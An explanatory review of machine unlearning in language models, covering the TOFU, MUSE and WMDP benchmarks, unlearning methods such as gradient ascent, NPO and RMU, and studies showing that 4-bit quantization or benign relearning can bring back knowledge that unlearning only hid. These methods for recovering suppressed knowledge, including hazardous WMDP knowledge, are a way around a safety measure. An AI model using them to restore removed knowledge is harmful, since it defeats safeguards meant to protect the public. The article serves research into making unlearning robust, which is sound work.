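# Quantization, pruning and weight noise as tests of machine unlearning

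## What unlearning does to a model and how removal is checked

Machine unlearning means editing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer shows a chosen part of what it learned. In a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that part may be one person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book, or knowledge that would help somebody build a weapon. Interest in unlearning is partly practical, because European data-protection law lets people demand the deletion of their data and copyright holders have sued AI companies. A model that has stopped showing a fact may still contain it. One way to check is to change the edited model slightly, by rounding its numbers, setting some of them to zero or adding random noise, and then ask about the fact again.

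Those numbers are the model's weights. A fairly small language model has about seven billion of them, and together they determine which word the model produces next. To train a model, engineers show it text, measure how badly it predicts each next word (the loss), and adjust every weight slightly to lower the loss. A fact learned this way usually isn't stored in one place where an engineer could erase it, so most unlearning methods train the model further with a different goal.

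Unlearning edits a *target model* to produce an *unlearned model*. The *forget set* is the data whose influence the edit should remove, and the *retain set* is the data on which the model must still perform well. *Utility* is how well the model performs on everything outside the forget set after the edit. The standard for success is the *retrained model*, which is trained only on the retain set. Ideally, the unlearned model would be indistinguishable from it. Retraining a large model for every deletion request would be far too expensive, so unlearning methods edit the existing model instead.

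### Three benchmarks

Producing a retrained model is practical if the knowledge to be removed was added late and in small quantity, and two of the most widely used benchmarks are designed this way. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, described each in 20 questions with answers, and fine-tuned existing models on them, meaning that it trained finished models further on this small body of text. Because the authors are fictional, the models could not have learned about them earlier. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B's score for overlap with the correct answers from 0.36 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1. The forget set consists of 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

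TOFU has two scores, forget quality and model utility. Forget quality is based on the average probability that the model gives to several wrong answers, divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test compares the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with the distribution in a model that learned only the retained authors. The score is the test's p-value, so a high score means that the two models are hard to tell apart. Model utility combines nine measurements on the retained authors, real authors and general facts so that one very bad result greatly lowers the score. None of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05, even on the smallest forget set. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language-model unlearning.

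In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter novels. They chose base models that had not been trained on this text, fine-tuned each on the forget and retain sets to get a target model, and fine-tuned another copy on the retain set alone to get the retrained model. MUSE evaluates six things. Three matter to the data's owner: whether the model still recites the text, whether it still answers questions about the text, and whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data. The other three matter to the company running the model: how useful the model remains, how well the unlearning method handles larger forget sets, and how well it handles successive requests.

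The retrained models in MUSE still score above zero, since a model can guess and some wrong answers share words with right ones. On questions about the Harry Potter books, the retrained model scored 28.9 out of 100 for overlap with the right answers, and the target model scored 59.4. A model that gives no answers about the forget set is therefore easy to distinguish from one that was never trained on the books, so unlearning should not aim for that.

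*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that are close to dangerous knowledge but don't reveal it. The published version has 3,668 questions. Successful unlearning lowers a model's accuracy on them towards 25%, the rate for random guessing among four options, without changing its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

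*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala et al., 2025) notes that TOFU and MUSE add new knowledge to a model by fine-tuning, whereas WMDP targets knowledge that off-the-shelf models already have. Facts added by fine-tuning are *implanted knowledge*. Because WMDP uses real knowledge, it has no retrained model to serve as a reference and uses chance accuracy instead. Implanted facts may also be stored differently in the weights from facts learned from many documents over a long training run, so a result on TOFU or MUSE may not hold on WMDP.

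### The objective and the methods

Most methods minimize a sum of two terms, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(y_f \mid x_f;\theta)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(y_r \mid x_r;\theta)\right]$$

θ stands for all the weights, x for a prompt and y for the text that follows it. The first term is large while the model still reproduces the forget set, and the second is large when the model does badly on the retain set. α sets the importance of the second term relative to the first. The methods differ mainly in the two losses they use.

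*Gradient ascent* has only the first term. It reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the forget set. That loss has no upper limit, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed in a simple model that the updates stay about as large for an example the model has already forgotten as for one it hasn't. The usual result is what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model writes gibberish. In MUSE, gradient ascent alone reduced the question-answering score to zero on both the forget set and the retain set.

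*Gradient difference* adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set to gradient ascent on the forget set. A similar method instead penalizes differences between the unlearned model's predictions on the retain set and the target model's. Lee and colleagues found that on the news articles, gradient ascent alone scored zero on retained questions, compared with 55.2 for the target model. Adding the first retain term raised the score to 27.3, and adding the second raised it to 44.8. But with the second term, the model still scored 50.2 on the forget set, well above the retrained model's 33.1.

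*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse half of each pair and puts the forget set there. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

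The fraction is the probability the edited model gives an answer divided by the probability the target model gave it, and β is a setting. Once the fraction is small, the logarithm is close to zero and the push to lower the answer's probability fades, which doesn't happen with gradient ascent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that NPO moves a model towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does, and that NPO becomes gradient ascent as β goes to zero. In MUSE, however, the model also lost all its utility under NPO with no retain term.

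Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Simplicity Prevails* that the comparison with the target model had been limiting NPO. *SimNPO* drops that comparison and instead uses the average log-probability of the answer's words and a margin, according to the formula in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026). SimNPO came first when Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods, though they had reservations about the ranking procedure.

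*RMU*, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, targets the model's activations, the intermediate numbers passed from layer to layer, rather than its answers. When the model reads hazardous text, RMU pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, at a larger scale than normal, so that later layers can make little use of them. It keeps the activations for ordinary encyclopedia text as they were. Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, and accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

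### Why the edited weights stay close to the originals

Unlearning moves the weights very little because it uses a small learning rate, the multiplier on each update. MUSE used 1e-5 (0.00001), and TOFU went no higher. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compare this with the peak rate in the original training of Llama 3 8B, which was 3e-4, or thirty times larger. With AdamW, the optimizer in both benchmarks, the learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move in one step, so a hundred steps at 1e-5 shift a weight by at most about 0.001.

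The comparison with Llama 3 somewhat overstates the contrast, since Llama 3 was trained from scratch and fine-tuning commonly uses lower learning rates. MUSE also used a learning rate of 1e-5 when it first trained its target models on the news articles and novels, so the implanted facts themselves came from small changes to the weights.

The retain term also limits the edit. The target model already does well on the retain set, so there is little to improve at first, and any change large enough to harm that performance raises the retain loss, which pushes the weights in the opposite direction. The term constrains the model's behavior rather than how far its weights move, so a large change that didn't affect performance on the retain set would not raise the retain loss. Small steps and early stopping make such a change unlikely. Lee and colleagues stopped each run once utility fell below the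 retrained model's, or after ten passes through the forget set. RMU updates the weights in only three layers.

### Suppression, removal and the relearning test

Unlearning *suppresses* knowledge if the weights still hold it but normal use does not bring it out, and *removes* it if the weights no longer hold it. Suppose a model has learned that a novelist was born in Lisbon. After unlearning, it replies "I don't know" when asked for her birthplace. If it still names the Tagus when asked which river she grew up beside, unlearning only suppressed the fact. If the fact were removed, no rewording, hint or tampering with the weights would get a better answer from this model than from one that was never trained on text about her.

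Ordinary benchmark questions are poor at distinguishing removal from suppression. Dorna and colleagues cite work by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the prompts raised some unlearned models' scores tenfold. One successful recovery is enough to establish suppression, but a failed attempt shows only that one method didn't work. For example, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the answers to WMDP questions off the activations of a model unlearned with RMU. The probes did little better than chance, and the team concluded that RMU does more than hide information superficially, though a different test later cast doubt on this.

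That test was relearning, which involves briefly fine-tuning the unlearned model and measuring how much of the forgotten knowledge returns. If the fine-tuning text contains the answers, however, even a model that had truly lost the knowledge would learn them from the text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by fine-tuning only on text that did not contain the answers to the test questions, an approach they call benign relearning.

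In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama-2 chat model to memorize an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then used gradient ascent to unlearn it. They then fine-tuned the model on general facts about the main characters, written by a GPT model and containing no text from the excerpt. Before unlearning, when the model was given the first half of a passage, its continuation overlapped with the true one at 0.84 out of 1. Unlearning cut this to 0.19, and fine-tuning brought it back to 0.78. The exact wording can't be inferred from general facts about the characters, so it must have survived in the weights.

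They also tested relearning on WMDP, by fine-tuning on paragraphs of general background that a GPT model wrote from public articles. An AI grader scored free-form answers from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B scored 5.92 before unlearning, 1.27 after unlearning with gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. This is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter result, because fine-tuning on background text could make a model's answers look more relevant to a grader even if the specific knowledge had not come back. On models unlearned with RMU, relearning easily restored multiple-choice performance but not sentence completions, and it worked much better for someone who knew which layer RMU had disturbed.

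A toy experiment suggests how relearning does this. Hu and colleagues had a model memorize lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". When the original lists had seven repetitions of the pair, "Mark" returned in 8% of trials after 7 steps of fine-tuning, 48% after 12 and 100% after 17. When they had only one, it never returned. Unlearning had made each name less likely but left the association between them, so training on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark". Fine-tuning on other kinds of text brought the pair back much less often, in 20% of trials with women's names and 9% with gibberish. Gibberish carries no information about which name follows "Anthony", so in those few cases changing the weights was apparently enough.

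A relearning test needs a baseline, because any model learns something from fine-tuning. Dorna and colleagues therefore compare how quickly an unlearned model and a model that never saw the forget set learn it. If the unlearned model is faster, it probably retained some of the knowledge after unlearning.

### Quantization, pruning and weight noise

A *weight-perturbation test* changes the weights by a fixed recipe, with no new text or further training, and then measures knowledge of the forget set again. Since the recipe adds no facts about the forget set, any answer that reliably comes back was already in the model.

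*Quantization* stores each weight at lower precision. Weights typically take up 16 bits each, and cutting that to 4 bits leaves only 16 possible values, so every weight in a group is rounded to the nearest one. Quantizing a model after training is called post-training quantization. *Magnitude pruning* sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. The share of weights set to zero is the *sparsity*. *Weight noise* means adding a small random number to each weight.

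Quantization and pruning are routinely used to compress models when memory is short. A model with seven billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on an ordinary graphics card. Pruning can also save memory and computation if the software and hardware take advantage of the zeros. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that 4-bit rounding brought back much of what unlearning had hidden, and because such compression is common, this could happen to a downloaded model with no attacker involved. Random noise has no comparable everyday use in finished models, so researchers add it deliberately to test whether unlearned knowledge returns.

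## Four-bit quantization and the return of forgotten knowledge

Most of the evidence that rounding can undo unlearning comes from one set of experiments, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They applied six unlearning methods to the target models that the MUSE team had published, rounded the resulting weights to 8 or 4 bits and ran the MUSE tests again. The knowledge to be unlearned had been implanted in the target models through five passes of fine-tuning on either the BBC articles or the Harry Potter novels.

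The six methods are three versions each of gradient ascent and NPO: one alone, one with the ordinary training loss on the retain set added, and one with the penalty for departing from the target model's predictions added. This penalty, the KL term, is named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Every run used a learning rate of 1e-5, with ten passes over News and five over Books.

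Zhang and colleagues used four of MUSE's six measures: recitation, answers about the forget set, utility (here, answers about the retain set) and privacy leakage. The first three measure overlap with the real text or the right answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Privacy leakage is zero if an outsider can recognize the forgotten texts as training data equally well from the unlearned model and the retrained model.

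The first experiments used simple rounding to the nearest value. Each cell in the table gives the full-precision score, followed by the 4-bit score.

| Model | Books, recitation | Books, questions | News, recitation | News, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 |
| Retrained | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
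| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 |

All sixteen scores for the four methods with a retain term rose at 4 bits. On News, three of the four models recited the articles almost exactly as well as the 4-bit target did. Zhang and colleagues calculate that models unlearned with a retain term kept 21% of the knowledge on average at full precision and 83% at 4 bits.

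The utility scores also suggest that rounding undid the whole edit, both the forgetting and the damage to retained knowledge. Rounding normally makes a model somewhat worse, and it lowered the target's score on retained questions from 55.2 to 48.2 on News and from 66.9 to 50.5 on Books. But seven of the eight models unlearned with a retain term improved on these questions. Gradient ascent with the KL term, for instance, rose from 23.1 to 45.8 on News. All eight ended up within three points of the 4-bit target.

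Privacy leakage followed the same pattern. On News, gradient ascent with the retain loss scored +87.1 at full precision, which means that the model tended to assign lower probabilities to the forgotten articles than to articles it was never trained on. At 4 bits, the score was −99.1, almost the same as the target model's −99.8, and an outsider could again recognize the forgotten articles as training data.

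Gradient ascent alone scored zero at every precision, but only because it had destroyed the model, as it did in the MUSE team's own runs. At full precision, NPO alone also reduced every question and recitation score to zero, but at 4 bits the News model scored 25.4 on questions about the forget set and 27.9 on questions about the retain set. A model that scores zero at full precision can therefore still contain much of what it learned.

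Very little changed at 8 bits. No recitation score for the methods with a retain term moved by more than 1.2 points, and the largest change on forget-set questions was a 5-point drop. Zhang and colleagues did not test 2-bit rounding because models perform too badly at that precision for the result to matter.

On News, two more careful 4-bit schemes, GPTQ and AWQ, gave nearly the same results as simple rounding. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and adjusts the weights to compensate for rounding errors, while AWQ gives extra protection to the weights that matter most. Both use a sample of ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, to decide what to preserve. For gradient ascent with the retain loss, recitation reached 24.8 with GPTQ and 25.2 with AWQ, compared with 25.0 with simple rounding. Neither scheme uses information about what the model was supposed to forget, so there was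 no reason for either to preserve the forgetting in particular.

### Calculating the recovery fraction

The share of knowledge that came back depends on which of the target's scores is used as the baseline. After gradient ascent with the KL term on Books, 4-bit quantization raised recitation from 13.0 to 75.6, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a rise from 13% of the original knowledge to about 89%. The 13% is 13.0 divided by 99.8, the target's score at full precision. The 89% is 75.6 divided by 85.3, the target's score at 4 bits. Dividing 75.6 by the full-precision score instead gives 76%.

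The 4-bit target is the better comparison because rounding would have removed some of the target model's knowledge even without unlearning. But both percentages include overlap that doesn't come from training on the books. The model retrained without the books scored 14.3 at full precision and 13.6 at 4 bits, so by this method it would appear to have kept about 15% of the knowledge.

The *recovery fraction* corrects for this by measuring how far the unlearned model has moved from the retrained model's score towards the target's, with all three models at the same precision:

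$$F_b = \frac{U_b - R_b}{T_b - R_b}$$

U, R and T are the scores of the unlearned, retrained and target models, and b is the number of bits. A value of 0 means that the unlearned model does as well as one that never saw the forget set, and a value of 1 means that it does as well as the target. For this example,

$$F_4 = \frac{75.6 - 13.6}{85.3 - 13.6} = \frac{62.0}{71.7} \approx 0.86$$

At full precision, the same calculation gives (13.0 − 14.3)/(99.8 − 14.3), or about −0.02. Rounding therefore moved this model from slightly below the retrained model to 86% of the way to the target.

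The correction lowers the overall average but does not change the main result. The average recovery fraction at 4 bits is 76%. Zhang and colleagues give no formula for their 21% and 83%, but they probably did something similar to dividing each of the sixteen scores by the target's score at the same precision, which gives averages of 23% and 86%.

That average covers a wide range. For recitation, the recovery fraction runs from 6% for gradient ascent with the retain loss on Books to 99% for NPO with the KL term on News. That Books model still recovered 76% on questions, so a single measure could have been misleading. The fraction is also less reliable when the target and retrained models score close together. On the Books questions, their scores are only 12.7 points apart at 4 bits, so a one-point change in the unlearned model's score moves the fraction by 8 percentage points.

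At full precision, the fraction is below zero in fourteen of the sixteen cases, so the unlearned model did worse than the retrained model, which had never seen the text. The two exceptions are the News questions under NPO with either retain term. With the retain loss, the unlearned model scored 46.1 against 33.1 for the retrained model, a fraction of 42%. Rounding raised the fraction to 84%, but much of this knowledge was available before rounding, even though the model had almost completely stopped reciting the articles, with a score of 0.3.

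Zhang and colleagues report two different full-precision recitation scores for the Books model in the worked example, 13.0 and, in a later table, 23.8. The 4-bit score is 75.6 in both places, so the recovery fraction at 4 bits stays the same, but the model may have forgotten less before quantization.

### Real people and a different kind of edit

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on RWKU, a benchmark for removing a model's knowledge of 200 famous people. The model's original training data already covers these people, so no fine-tuning is needed to teach it about them. The team tried gradient ascent, NPO and a method that trains the model to reply that it doesn't know the answer.

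Before unlearning, the model scored 76.4 on questions about these people. Gradient ascent lowered this to 27.6, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 49.3, recovering 44% of the loss. Training the model to refuse gave a similar result, with rounding raising the score from 25.7 to 47.3. After NPO, rounding recovered much less, raising the score from 36.1 to 42.7, or 16% of the loss. The losses are measured from the original model's full-precision score because the team did not report its 4-bit score. If rounding also lowered the original model's score, as it did in MUSE, these percentages understate how much of the knowledge returned.

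Quantization recovered more knowledge on harder questions written to get around the unlearning. On these, the score of the model trained to refuse rose from 34.2 to 66.9, close to the original 77.7. Its score on fill-in-the-blank questions fell from 76.6 to 66.6. Refusal training had barely lowered that score from the original 85.9, so there was little to recover, and the fall probably reflects ordinary damage from rounding.

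Another appendix experiment applied RMU, which disturbs a model's activations, to the Harry Potter books. It tested RMU alone and with latent adversarial training, in which an adversary disturbs the model's activations during training so that the model learns to withstand this. With RMU alone, quantizing to 4 bits raised the recitation score from 14.2 to 50.5 and the score on forget-set questions from 0.0 to 29.3. With latent adversarial training, the scores rose almost as much, from 11.7 to 43.0 and from 0.0 to 27.4.

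Both models had also scored zero on retained questions at full precision, far worse than RMU's results on WMDP would suggest. After rounding, they scored 41.8 and 37.9. The experiment therefore shows that rounding restored broken models, and it provides less evidence about how a well-tuned RMU edit would hold up.

### Later measurements

Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same six methods on the same two datasets as a baseline for their own method, but got a different result. Of the sixteen forget-set scores for methods with a retain term, thirteen fell at 4 bits, two stayed at zero and one rose by one point.

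In some of these runs, the model had forgotten too little for anything to return. For example, gradient ascent with the retain loss lowered recitation on News only from 56.9 to 52.2. But on Books, gradient ascent with either retain term reduced recitation from 99.7 to zero, and the models could still answer questions about the retain set. At 4 bits, both models still recited nothing, although the 4-bit target scored 94.8. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, recitation had returned to 75.6 in the version with the KL term.

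Abitante and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as consistent with the idea that rounding erases small edits, citing worse scores across the board at 4 bits. But a lower forget-set score means the model shows less of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Most of these drops look like general damage from rounding, which also lowered the target model's scores.

The two teams' models already differed before rounding. Abitante and colleagues report using Llama-2-7B throughout, whereas MUSE's Books models were based on ICLM-7B. Abitante and colleagues' gradient-ascent models could still answer many questions about the books, scoring about 35, while Zhang and colleagues' scored 2.9 and 15.1. The edits were evidently different, and a larger edit would be harder for rounding to undo. The comparison has no retrained model, so there is no way to calculate a recovery fraction. Still, the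 result is a failure to replicate, and it means that the benchmark and unlearning objective don't determine whether knowledge returns.

In the benchmark study *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027) found that forgotten knowledge returned with one unlearning method but not another. On Books, their NPO model scored 2.1 on forget-set questions at both full precision and 8 bits, but 30.3 at 4 bits. The 4-bit result agrees well with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose 4-bit retrained and target models scored 24.1 and 36.8 on the same kind of test.

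With RMU, Fan and colleagues saw the forget-set score fall from 24.4 at full precision to 8.2 at 4 bits, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen it rise from zero to 29.3. The utility scores help to explain the difference. Fan and colleagues started with a working model that scored 59.6 on retained questions, and 4-bit quantization reduced this to 25.8. Because the model also got worse on retained questions, its low forget-set score at 4 bits is poor evidence that the knowledge was gone.

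The same study tested WMDP, where the dangerous knowledge comes from the model's original training. Using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues found no recovery. NPO left accuracy at 28% at every precision, and RMU went from 27% to 26%, with 25% being chance. But this test used only multiple-choice questions, which the paper argues elsewhere can miss knowledge. When the RMU model answered WMDP questions in its own words at full precision, another model judged that 16% of its answers contained the correct one, compared with 70% before unlearning. Quantization might therefore bring back knowledge that a multiple-choice score doesn't detect.

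### Small and uneven recovery on WMDP

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, ran a larger test on WMDP. They applied six existing unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B, then rounded the models' weights to NF4, a common 4-bit format whose values lie closer together near zero. They report that accuracy recovers by up to 0.05 in their abstract and by 0.06 to 0.07 for gradient-based methods in their introduction, but neither figure matches their main table.

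In that table, accuracy rose at 4 bits in 21 of the 36 combinations of method, model and subject, stayed the same in nine and fell in six. Of the 21 rises, 19 were smaller than 0.06. Llama's biggest rise on biosecurity was from 0.260 to 0.310, after unlearning with gradient ascent. It had scored 0.763 before unlearning. If chance accuracy is used in place of a retrained model's score, Llama went from 2% to 12% of the way back to its original score.

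Both of the larger rises came from Qwen on cybersecurity, where the original accuracy was 0.537. Accuracy rose from 0.270 to 0.403 with SimNPO, and from 0.333 to 0.443 when SimNPO was combined with a method that tries to keep updates from affecting retained knowledge. On the same scale, these are rises from 7% to 53% and from 29% to 67%. They are similar in size to some of the recoveries on MUSE, and they involve knowledge that nobody had implanted.

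A third large rise is doubtful because Sadhu and colleagues report the result for gradient ascent on Qwen and cybersecurity twice, once as a rise of 0.017 and once as 0.233. Their average for gradient ascent, 0.057 across six combinations, uses the larger figure. With the smaller one, it would be about 0.02. They tried NPO, SimNPO and the combined method on eight models and three subjects, and the average changes were −0.009, +0.005 and +0.006.

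Many of those smaller models had hardly unlearned anything. For example, NPO reduced Qwen-3-4B's biosecurity accuracy only from 0.731 to 0.718. Other models had forgotten too much. All five Llama models that showed exactly zero change on WMDP scored below 0.30 on MMLU, where the original model scored 0.603 and chance is 0.25. As with gradient ascent on MUSE, the forbidden knowledge stayed hidden, but most other knowledge was lost. Averaging over such models makes recovery look smaller than it would be among models that somebody might use.

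The smallest differences may be noise. Sadhu and colleagues say they tested each model on 100 fixed questions, so a rise of 0.05 would be five more correct answers. They may have used more questions, perhaps 300, since they report scores such as 0.763, and the same rise would then be fifteen answers. They also didn't test the target model at 4 bits. If rounding lowered that model's accuracy by a few points, it could also have hidden a recovery of about the same size in the unlearned models.

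### Rounding only the edit

In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) report large recoveries, but from a different kind of test. They froze the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and trained only adapters, small sets of extra weights that change its behavior, so all the unlearning was in the adapters. They simulated rounding only the adapters.

On TOFU's fictional authors, four methods had reduced accuracy on the forget set to below 0.05. Quantizing to 4 bits raised it from 0.028 to 0.262 for gradient ascent, from 0.008 to 0.151 for gradient difference, and from 0.037 to 0.212 and 0.011 to 0.051 for the other two. Accuracy on the retain set stayed a little over 0.5. The almost 19-fold increase for gradient difference, which Khan and Sohel emphasize, is large mainly because the starting accuracy was so close to zero. Methods that failed to unlearn scored around 0.6, so even gradient ascent recovered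 less than half of the knowledge.

The 8-bit results cast doubt on the simulation. Every method scored exactly 0.000 on the forget set at 8 bits, which Khan and Sohel take to mean that 8-bit rounding is harmless. But one of the models, trained with NPO, had never unlearned the forget set and scored 0.636 at full precision and 0.613 at 4 bits. A model with those scores should not drop to zero at 8 bits. Something probably went wrong in the 8-bit rounding or in the scoring, and it may also have affected the 4-bit results.

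The recovery also disappeared under more ordinary conditions, when Khan and Sohel merged the adapters into the model and quantized everything to 4 bits with standard software. At 8 bits, two of the merged models recovered somewhat, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues had found. In the set-up *DurableUn* describes, the adapters normally stay at 16 bits, so someone who downloads and compresses an unlearned model would not be repeating the original test.

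Khan and Sohel ran part of their study more than once, which helps in judging the other studies. For SalUn, a method that edits only the weights most relevant to the forget set, the 4-bit score was 0.051 in the main experiment. It averaged 0.100 over three runs that differed only in random seed, with a standard deviation of 0.049. Differences of a few points between single runs may therefore mean very little.

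### Does it matter that the knowledge was implanted?

Recovery is generally large on MUSE and small on WMDP, perhaps because MUSE's knowledge is implanted by fine-tuning. The best support for this explanation comes from Fan and colleagues, who used NPO on both benchmarks and found a clear recovery only on MUSE. A few passes of fine-tuning change the weights only slightly, so a small edit may be enough to hide what the model learned, and rounding can undo small edits. Knowledge learned from many documents might need a larger edit to hide it.

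Khan and Sohel's results point weakly in the same direction. Their adapter test recovered knowledge about TOFU's invented authors, but on questions about ten historical figures, including Einstein and Darwin, accuracy fell at 4 bits for all three standard unlearning methods. With gradient ascent, it fell from 0.110 to 0.030. However, the problems with their rounding simulation also apply here.

Implantation can't be the whole explanation. The knowledge about famous people in RWKU was not implanted, yet gradient ascent still lost 44% of its apparent forgetting there. Two of the Qwen models recovered about half of the cybersecurity accuracy that unlearning had removed. Abitante and colleagues saw almost no recovery on MUSE, where the knowledge was implanted.

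The WMDP experiments also differ from MUSE in ways that would make recovery harder to detect. They use multiple-choice questions, which can miss knowledge that a model would show when answering in its own words. Several of the unlearned models were too damaged to answer most questions. Fan and colleagues searched learning rates up to 5e-5 on WMDP, five times the rate that Zhang and colleagues used on MUSE, and a higher rate can produce a larger change to the weights.

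Implanted knowledge probably comes back more easily, but these studies don't show how much of the difference this explains. To measure that, researchers would need to use the same method to unlearn both implanted facts and similar facts from the original training in one model, then ask about both in the same way before and after rounding. None of the five studies did this.

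## Why rounding can undo a small edit

The usual explanation for these recoveries is that unlearning changes most weights by too little for 4-bit storage to register. Zhang and colleagues explain it with the simplest kind of quantization, which rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

$$Q(w)=\Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

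N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group that shares the step. Every weight within half a step of the same multiple of Δ gets the same stored value. This range is called a bin, and its width is Δ.

In their example, the largest weight is 200, so the bins are 25 wide at 4 bits (200/8) and about 1.56 wide at 8 bits (200/128). Suppose unlearning raises a weight from 30 to 34. At 4 bits, both values round to 25 and the edit disappears. At 8 bits, 30 rounds to 29.7 and 34 rounds to 34.4, so the edit remains.

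Zhang and colleagues argue that most edits disappear at 4 bits because the unlearned model's weights are so close to the target model's that nearly all of them round to the same values. The 4-bit unlearned model is therefore almost the same as the 4-bit target, which still has most of the target's knowledge. At 8 bits the bins are 16 times narrower, so more of the edits change a stored value and the forgetting persists.

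This argument fits the MUSE results well, including the return of retained knowledge that unlearning had damaged. But whether an edit survives rounding depends on where in the bin the weight started, as well as on the size of the edit. An edit from 37 to 38 crosses the boundary at 37.5 and moves the stored value from 25 to 50, while an edit from 13 to 37 leaves the stored value at 25. Only an edit at least as large as the whole bin is certain to change the stored value. Zhang and colleagues instead treat the bin width as a threshold, writing in one place that an edit must exceed a whole bin to show up after rounding, and in another that it must exceed half a bin, or 12.5 in the example.

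### How large the edits are

Sadhu and colleagues compared edits to Llama-3.1-8B with the bins of the NF4 format. The smallest gap between neighboring NF4 values is 0.0796 times a scale that varies by group of weights. The median scale in the layers they examined was 0.015, so the narrowest bins are about 0.0012 wide. They multiplied this by an adjustable factor of 0.704 to get their bin width of 8.4e-4.

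Gradient ascent on the whole model changed the weights by a root mean square of 1.21e-6, and gradient ascent on only three layers changed the weights in those layers by 2.12e-5. Sadhu and colleagues report that these edits are 828 and 47 times smaller than the bin width, although dividing the bin width of 8.4e-4 by the edit sizes gives 694 and 40. Their abstract applies the range of 47 to 828 to all their baselines, but they report edit sizes only for these two.

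The bin width is also approximate. Sadhu and colleagues report that the average size of a weight is 60% of the scale and that 65% of the weights are smaller than 8% of the scale. Since no weight can be larger than the scale, the second figure would limit the average to about 40%, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) counted how many weights stay in the same bin after unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the MUSE news articles, then made it unlearn some of them using gradient ascent with the retain loss. The average edit was 2.97e-5, and 83% of the weights did not change. At 4 bits, between 99.94% and 100.00% of the weights stayed in the same bin, depending on whether the bins divided the range of each weight matrix or of the whole model.

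At 8 bits, 99.0% to 99.2% of weights stayed in the same bin. The bin argument would therefore predict that 8-bit rounding undoes forgetting, but Zhang and colleagues found that forgetting survives it. This may be because Mishra and Mehreen's bins were much wider than those of a working quantized model. They used one range for the whole model, which made the bins 0.268 wide at 4 bits and 0.0167 at 8 bits. Sadhu and colleagues give an average weight of only 0.009 for a Llama model of similar size, so rounding to bins 0.268 wide would make such a model unusable. Quantization software normally uses a separate range for each small group of weights, which makes the bins much narrower.

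Mishra and Mehreen's test scores confirm that the counts don't describe the quantized models they ran. If every weight had kept its bin, the 4-bit unlearned model would have been identical to the 4-bit target. But when they quantized both with standard software, the unlearned model scored 24.4 on recitation and the target scored 36.2, so some of the edit must have survived.

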